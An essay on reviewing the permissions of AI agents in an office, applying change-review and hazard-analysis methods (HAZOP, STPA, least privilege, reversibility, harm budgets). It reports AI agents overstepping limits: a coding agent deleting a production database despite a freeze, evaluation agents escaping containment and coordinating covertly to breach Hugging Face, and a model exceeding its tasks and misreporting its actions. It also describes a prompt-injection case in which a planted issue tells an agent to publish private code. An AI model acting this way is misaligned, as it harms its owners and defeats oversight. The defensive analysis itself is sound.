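These are correlations, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If so, many of the organisations with the strictest boards would already have had the most failures, and a board that helped somewhat could still look useless. The rate of failed changes also counts all failures equally, whether they break a web page for a minute or send money to a fraudster.

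The finding about large batches applies to permissions. If the review takes ten weeks, owners will put everything they might need into one request. When an agent gets three permissions on the same day and then makes wrong payments, nobody knows which permission to withdraw.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change, that automated tests catch faults early, and that the riskiest changes get extra scrutiny. Its main criticism of review boards is that people far from the work may not understand what a change will do. The review of the payment request includes a clerk who handles invoices and an engineer who knows the payment tool, which addresses much of that criticism. DORA also leaves boards the decisions that trade business risk against speed, and whether to let an agent pay suppliers without approval is one of those decisions.

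People who approve an agent's actions one at a time seem to stop checking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that alone proves little because most of the commands are probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

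An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both, so keeping the human as well would have added little. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode at that time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

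In the payment request, the clerk who releases 900 similar drafts a month may be approving them by habit. If so, the company loses less than it thinks by removing her. The planted errors in shadow mode would test this. But a review team that considers three requests a week is probably less prone to approving by habit than a user who has just clicked "approve" for the fiftieth time. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many probably do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous, but they have clearly read it.

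### Who sets the pace

Companies can slow the pace of change, so it is not a fixed obstacle to formal review. As described earlier, two leading developers stopped parts of their own work in 2026, when OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long-running tasks and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies face far more pressure to move quickly than an office that pays invoices does.

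Both pauses followed a failure, however, and each company decided for itself when to resume. The pauses show that a developer can stop when it has a strong enough reason, but they don't show that it would wait for a review before anything has gone wrong.

Anthropic's change to Claude Code comes closer to that. Auto mode became the default for individual users and small teams within a week, but Anthropic left it optional at first for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. It planned to extend the default to them the following month. That is too soon for a seven-week trial, but administrators can also lock the old setting for their whole organisation and take as long as they like over the review.

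The accounts office could ask its own supplier for similar terms, such as notice before any change to the model and access to the old version for three months afterwards. That would leave time to run the trial and a few weeks to deal with any problems. If the supplier refuses, the office can't count on the tested model still being available next month. It should then grant only permissions that would be acceptable for an untested model, because it will eventually be using one.

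## Whether open-ended tasks defeat hazard analysis

An agent that never changed could still be hard to review if nobody knew beforehand what people would ask it to do. The accounts-payable agent has one job. Suppose the company also wants an office assistant that any employee can use. One employee might ask it to book a trip to Lyon, another to chase a late delivery, and another to tidy a shared folder. The assistant has ten tools, and a team must review them before it starts.

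The argument against such a review is that it looks for departures from a design intent, and the assistant has no fixed design intent because its users set its tasks. The team can't list everything the assistant might do instead, because the list would be far too long. On this argument, a team that approves the assistant anyway is approving something it has not examined.

### Counting the sequences

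An agent with ten tools can make 1,000 different sequences of three calls, and an eleventh tool adds 331. Many tasks need more than three calls. For sequences of ten calls, ten tools allow ten billion, and an eleventh adds nearly 16 billion. Reviewing the original ten billion at one minute each would take a team about 19,000 years.

These figures count only the possible orders of the tools. A single call to a payment tool with 300 vendors on file and a €500 limit can take 15 million forms, one for each combination of vendor and amount in cents. An email can contain any text.

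Reviewing each call separately would be quicker but would miss combinations like the leak of bank details through two individually harmless tools. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, is built around such combinations. Iyer adds that software testing assumes someone can list a system's states, whereas an agent decides at runtime which tools to call and therefore which data it touches.

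Hazard review can work even when a system has too many possible states to list. A reactor is one such system, since its temperature and pressure can take any value. Reviewers can still use HAZOP on it because physics lets one finding cover many states. For example, a vessel that withstands 11 kg/cm² will also withstand 9 kg/cm² at the same temperature. Piping also limits how many connections they have to review. Liquid goes only where a pipe leads, so a row of ten vessels has nine connections.

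Unlike the equipment in a chemical plant, an agent's tools are not connected by fixed pipes. Doshi and colleagues explain in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that tool output usually goes into the model's context, the text it works from, where it can influence everything the model does afterwards. With ten tools, each can therefore affect the other nine, which makes 90 one-way connections. Closing a valve also stops the liquid, but an agent whose tool call fails may try to get the same result with another tool.

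The argument that open-ended tasks defeat hazard analysis fails only if the owners limit what an agent can do, as physics and piping limit what a reactor can do.

### Starting from losses, or from the task

A company can suffer only a few kinds of loss, however many tasks its agents have. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists six losses and 18 hazards for an agent with open-ended research tasks. One of the hazards is that the agent creates unauthorised communication channels. With the office assistant, the company might lose money, confidential data or records, or be bound by unwanted commitments. Giving the assistant an eleventh tool may not add a new kind of loss.

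This makes the search for hazards manageable, but each hazard still has to become a constraint that a program can enforce. For the accounts-payable agent, "money that the company does not owe" can be defined as a payment without a matching purchase order. The trip to Lyon has no purchase order, and whether a €240 hotel room is a mistake depends on what the employee wanted. Doshi and colleagues say they avoid general-purpose agents because the agents' wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements.

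Each of the assistant's tasks has a fixed intent, even though the assistant itself may not. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies give people permissions by role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when somebody assigns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit approval for anything outside it.

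Granting an agent only the permissions its task needs could greatly reduce its access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that must summarise the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code). The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can open.

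However, the software has to infer correctly what a task requires. "Summarise the open issues" is clear, but "sort out the Lyon trip" could require a calendar, a payment card and the employee's passport details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing work into tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

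*Ajar* (2026) measured both kinds of error in five defences for agents, recording how much unnecessary authority each defence leaves open and how many of a task's necessary calls it allows. Two defences left open almost the same share of unnecessary authority (a difference of less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their completion rates on ordinary tasks differed by 37 percentage points. A defence can look strict because it refuses a lot, so an owner should ask for both measurements.

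The hazard team can't attend every task, but it can review the most authority the software may ever assign, which Parkinson and colleagues call the envelope. That envelope could still be very wide for an assistant that anyone may ask for anything.

### Checking the effect instead of the task

Of the 1,000 three-call sequences, 271 include at least one call to the payment tool. All 271 have to pass that tool's checks, so the team can review the checks once instead of reviewing each sequence. The work then grows with the number of tools, and each new tool adds 28 prompts to a HAZOP, however long the agent's tasks are.

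For payments and deletions, this is the best reply to the argument. The tool can block a second payment for the same invoice, or the deletion of a folder the company must keep, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

Hazard analysis works less well for sending messages, because the harm depends on what the agent has read. Parkinson and colleagues deal with this by reducing the agent's history to three yes-or-no facts: whether it has had access to untrusted input, to sensitive data, and to a way to send things out or change them. Their rule forbids combining all three in one session. The team then has only eight combinations to consider, one of them forbidden, instead of billions of sequences.

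In their example, the coding agent reads a public issue containing a planted instruction to collect and publish its user's private code. The agent obtains access to private repositories one at a time. When it asks for permission to write to the public project, the system refuses. The system refuses again half an hour later, after the agent has lost access to the private code, because the code may still be in its context. The example is a simulation with illustrative numbers, so it shows the rule's logic but doesn't measure its performance.

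The rule would be awkward in an office. To chase a late delivery, the assistant reads the vendor's email, which is untrusted, looks up the order, which may be confidential, and sends a reply. This ordinary task combines all three facts, so a person would have to approve each reply or the owners would have to allow an exception.

Like Doshi and colleagues' rules, this one depends on correct labels. It also requires that the agent have no way to act without passing through the checkpoint, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption.

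### Bounding harm that nobody foresaw

A limit can protect the company against a failure that nobody listed on a worksheet. The payment tool's daily cap of €10,000 holds whether the agent misreads invoices, obeys a fraudster or goes wrong in a new way.

The limit has to cover the total across all agents as well as each action. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) compares checks on single actions with a shared risk budget for a whole fleet of agents, from which a trusted program deducts an amount before each effect takes place. The checks approved every action, yet the fleet exceeded its risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept the fleet within the limit in every run where the program deducted the right amounts, but how to set those amounts remains an open problem. Simple caps can fail in the same way. If the company runs five agents with a cap of €10,000 each, it can lose €50,000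 in a day without any agent exceeding its cap.

Harm is also easier to bound if the company can reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes:

- The action changes nothing, such as reading an invoice.
- Somebody can undo it exactly, such as moving a file to another folder.
- Somebody can make up for it at a cost. For example, the company can ask a vendor to return a payment.
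- Nothing can make up for it.

Changing an agent's tools, rather than planning more cleverly, is the only way to make the effects of its actions easier to repair. For example, a tool can make an action reversible or delay a step that can't be reversed. Iyer's list of public incidents includes a coding agent from the company Replit, which deleted a live production database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. A backup the agent can't access can turn such a deletion from a permanent loss into some hours of repair work. The office assistant's emails could wait in an outbox for 15 minutes, though the delay helps only if somebody checks the outbox.

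Disclosure is the hardest effect to bound. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes that tools declare how reversible their actions are, treats disclosure separately from other effects. The company can set a limit of 10,000 euros, but a limit on the number of customer files disclosed wouldn't reliably limit the harm, because one file may matter more than a thousand others. Disclosure also can't be undone, because nobody can make the recipient forget what was in the file.

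Parkinson and colleagues accept that their own design has this limit. It deducts from an agent's budget for every minute that the agent holds extra authority, and withdraws the authority when the budget runs out. In the simulated attack, the agent still had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The rule against combinations stopped it from publishing them. Without that rule, a few seconds of access might have been enough to do so. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners either forbid any authority whose misuse can't be undone or require approval for each use.

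Companies also rely on budgets and spending limits for employees, without listing everything a new office manager might do. But an employee may stay within a limit partly because she expects an audit. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent has no fear of audit, so the system has to enforce the agent's limits.

### Narrow agents and general tools

The company could also do without a general assistant. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with one task each, which they think are more feasible to secure and still valuable to a business. One agent could book travel, another chase deliveries and a third tidy folders. A team could write a design intent for each. If each had four tools, the three agents would have 192 possible three-call sequences in total, compared with 1,000 for the general assistant.

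That advantage shrinks if the agents can pass work or data to one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine, so that its owners can add an approval or redesign the arrangement before anyone uses it. For example, three narrow agents that share a mailbox need to be reviewed as a group.

Owners should distinguish a narrow task from a narrow tool. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published tools, separates tools for constrained settings, such as a single service, from tools for open ones, such as a web browser. A general assistant with 50 narrow tools is still fairly easy to review, because each tool can check its own effects. Researchers have begun to try this approach in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which replaces an agent's few general tools with many specific ones. It notes that most frameworks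 for general agents still rely on a browser, a command shell or a Python interpreter.

An agent with a narrow task is harder to review when its tool is general, and AI companies are selling such agents. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed its GPT-6 Astra model to move through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build a connection to each application. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests using Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, to read incoming invoices and enter them into accounting programs.

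This is close to the accounts-payable agent's job. If the company switched to such a model, it might lose the payment tool and all the checks in it, because the agent would click the same buttons in the accounting program as a clerk. The agent's login would determine what it was allowed to do. The accounting program could still refuse any payment above €500 if the agent had its own login, but an agent using a clerk's login could do everything the clerk can do.

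### One permission that contains many others

A command shell, which runs typed instructions on a computer, takes up one line in a list of permissions, but it may let an agent read, change and delete files, install programs and connect to other machines. A browser logged in to an employee's accounts lets the agent do whatever the employee can do on those sites.

If a HAZOP team wrote the design intent for a shell as "It runs the commands that the task requires", the intended commands would depend entirely on the task. The guide word "other than", applied to the command, would then cover every command the task does not require. Approving a shell this way is like reviewing a whole system with a form designed for a single component.

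A shell can also undermine the narrower tools available to the same agent. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. If the office assistant has a file-deletion tool with built-in checks and a shell that can delete the same files, those checks provide very little protection.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that a skill for handling spreadsheets should not need unrestricted shell access, but finds that current agents offer only limited ways to separate such privileges. Removing the shell is often simplest. When the work needs a shell, as programming does, the team can review the container it runs in instead of the commands. The Singapore Consensus asks cloud companies to provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.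 If a shell can reach only copies of ten files and has no network access or passwords, it can damage only those copies. As long as the container enforces these limits, the team doesn't need to know which command would cause the damage.

### When an agent reaches further than its authority

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a containment failure in July 2026. The company was running cybersecurity evaluations, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in environments designed to keep the models off the internet. The agents got online and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another and divided up the work.

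Nobody had granted them any of this. Their permissions did include a shared internal service for installing software, which they used in ways its owners had not intended. A list of their permissions would have shown that service as one modest entry. Parkinson and colleagues use "effective authority" to mean everything an agent can actually cause, including through the passwords and services within its reach. A system that issues permissions can count only the ones it has issued, so it can miss some of that authority.

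No review team could have listed software flaws that nobody yet knew about. The hazard was easier to foresee, since unauthorised communication was on Mylius's list ten months earlier. One of the conditions that led to it was also easier to foresee. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A team that knew nothing about the flaws could still have asked what an agent would do if it couldn't finish its task.

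Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. By OpenAI's account, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much this mattered. They closed a known route and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had found other ways through.

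Change review can help here because it also covers restarts after repairs. The engineers in Kletz's example from 1972 inspected the connected equipment for the same damage before restarting. The equivalent at OpenAI would have been to look for other routes of the same kind, which might or might not have found the ones the agents used.

An agent can also exceed its authority without bypassing any barrier if the limit exists only as an instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools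 or services even when that could be unsafe.

The same model had become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. Open-ended tasks make this harder because the user wants the agent to push through obstacles but also has to trust it to judge where the task ends. Such a model has far more room to exceed its scope as an assistant with a browser and an instruction to stay within the travel budget than with a payment tool that refuses anything above €500. The assistant's tools should keep their own logs so that nobody has to rely on its report of what it did.

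OpenAI's tests found the fault and the company gave up the model's planned launch, which shows that a review before release can work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its most capable systems. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, so it did not rely only on better behaviour.

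### Which permissions a team can review

The argument from open-ended tasks applies to some permissions but not others, and the same agent may have both kinds. At the gate, the team should therefore classify each permission separately rather than the agent as a whole. For each one, the team can ask whether it can state the permission's purpose without knowing the task, and whether something outside the agent limits the loss if the agent misuses it.

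| What a review can do | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the permission like a plant change | Paying a vendor against a purchase order, up to a limit; changing one field in a vendor's record, with the old value saved; booking a meeting room | The team can write a design intent, and the tool enforces the limits. |
| Only bound the harm | A shell that can reach only copies of files; a prepaid card with €200 on it; deleting files that a separate backup keeps for 30 days | The team can't predict how the agent will use the permission, but it can work out the most that the company could lose. |
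| Nothing meaningful at present | An unrestricted shell on a machine with live passwords; a browser logged in to an employee's accounts; the power to install new tools or grant permissions | The team can neither list the uses nor limit the loss. |

If the team can write the intent but nothing limits the loss, the request should go back until engineers have built a limit. The limit on emailing outsiders depends on what else the agent can see. An agent that has read nothing confidential can send a limited number of messages, while one that has read customers' files needs a person's approval for each message.

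For the permissions in the last row, a completed form would contain a signature but no analysis. The owners can refuse the request or have engineers redesign it, by moving the shell into a container or giving the browser an account with its own limits. Some owners will want to accept the risk instead, as a plant may also do, but only after someone has determined what the risk is.

A permission can also move down the table without being changed. A container may hold a model that can't find new software flaws but fail to contain one that can. OpenAI says that Terra, the model it suggests for entering invoices, meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra. An office that has approved a shell in a container should therefore retest the container before switching to a more capable model.

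Better measurement of what an agent can reach might one day move some permissions up. Parkinson and colleagues list that measurement as an unsolved problem, and nobody has yet built their system. For now, the office assistant could start with the calendar, the backed-up folders and a prepaid card for train tickets, but it would not get the browser.
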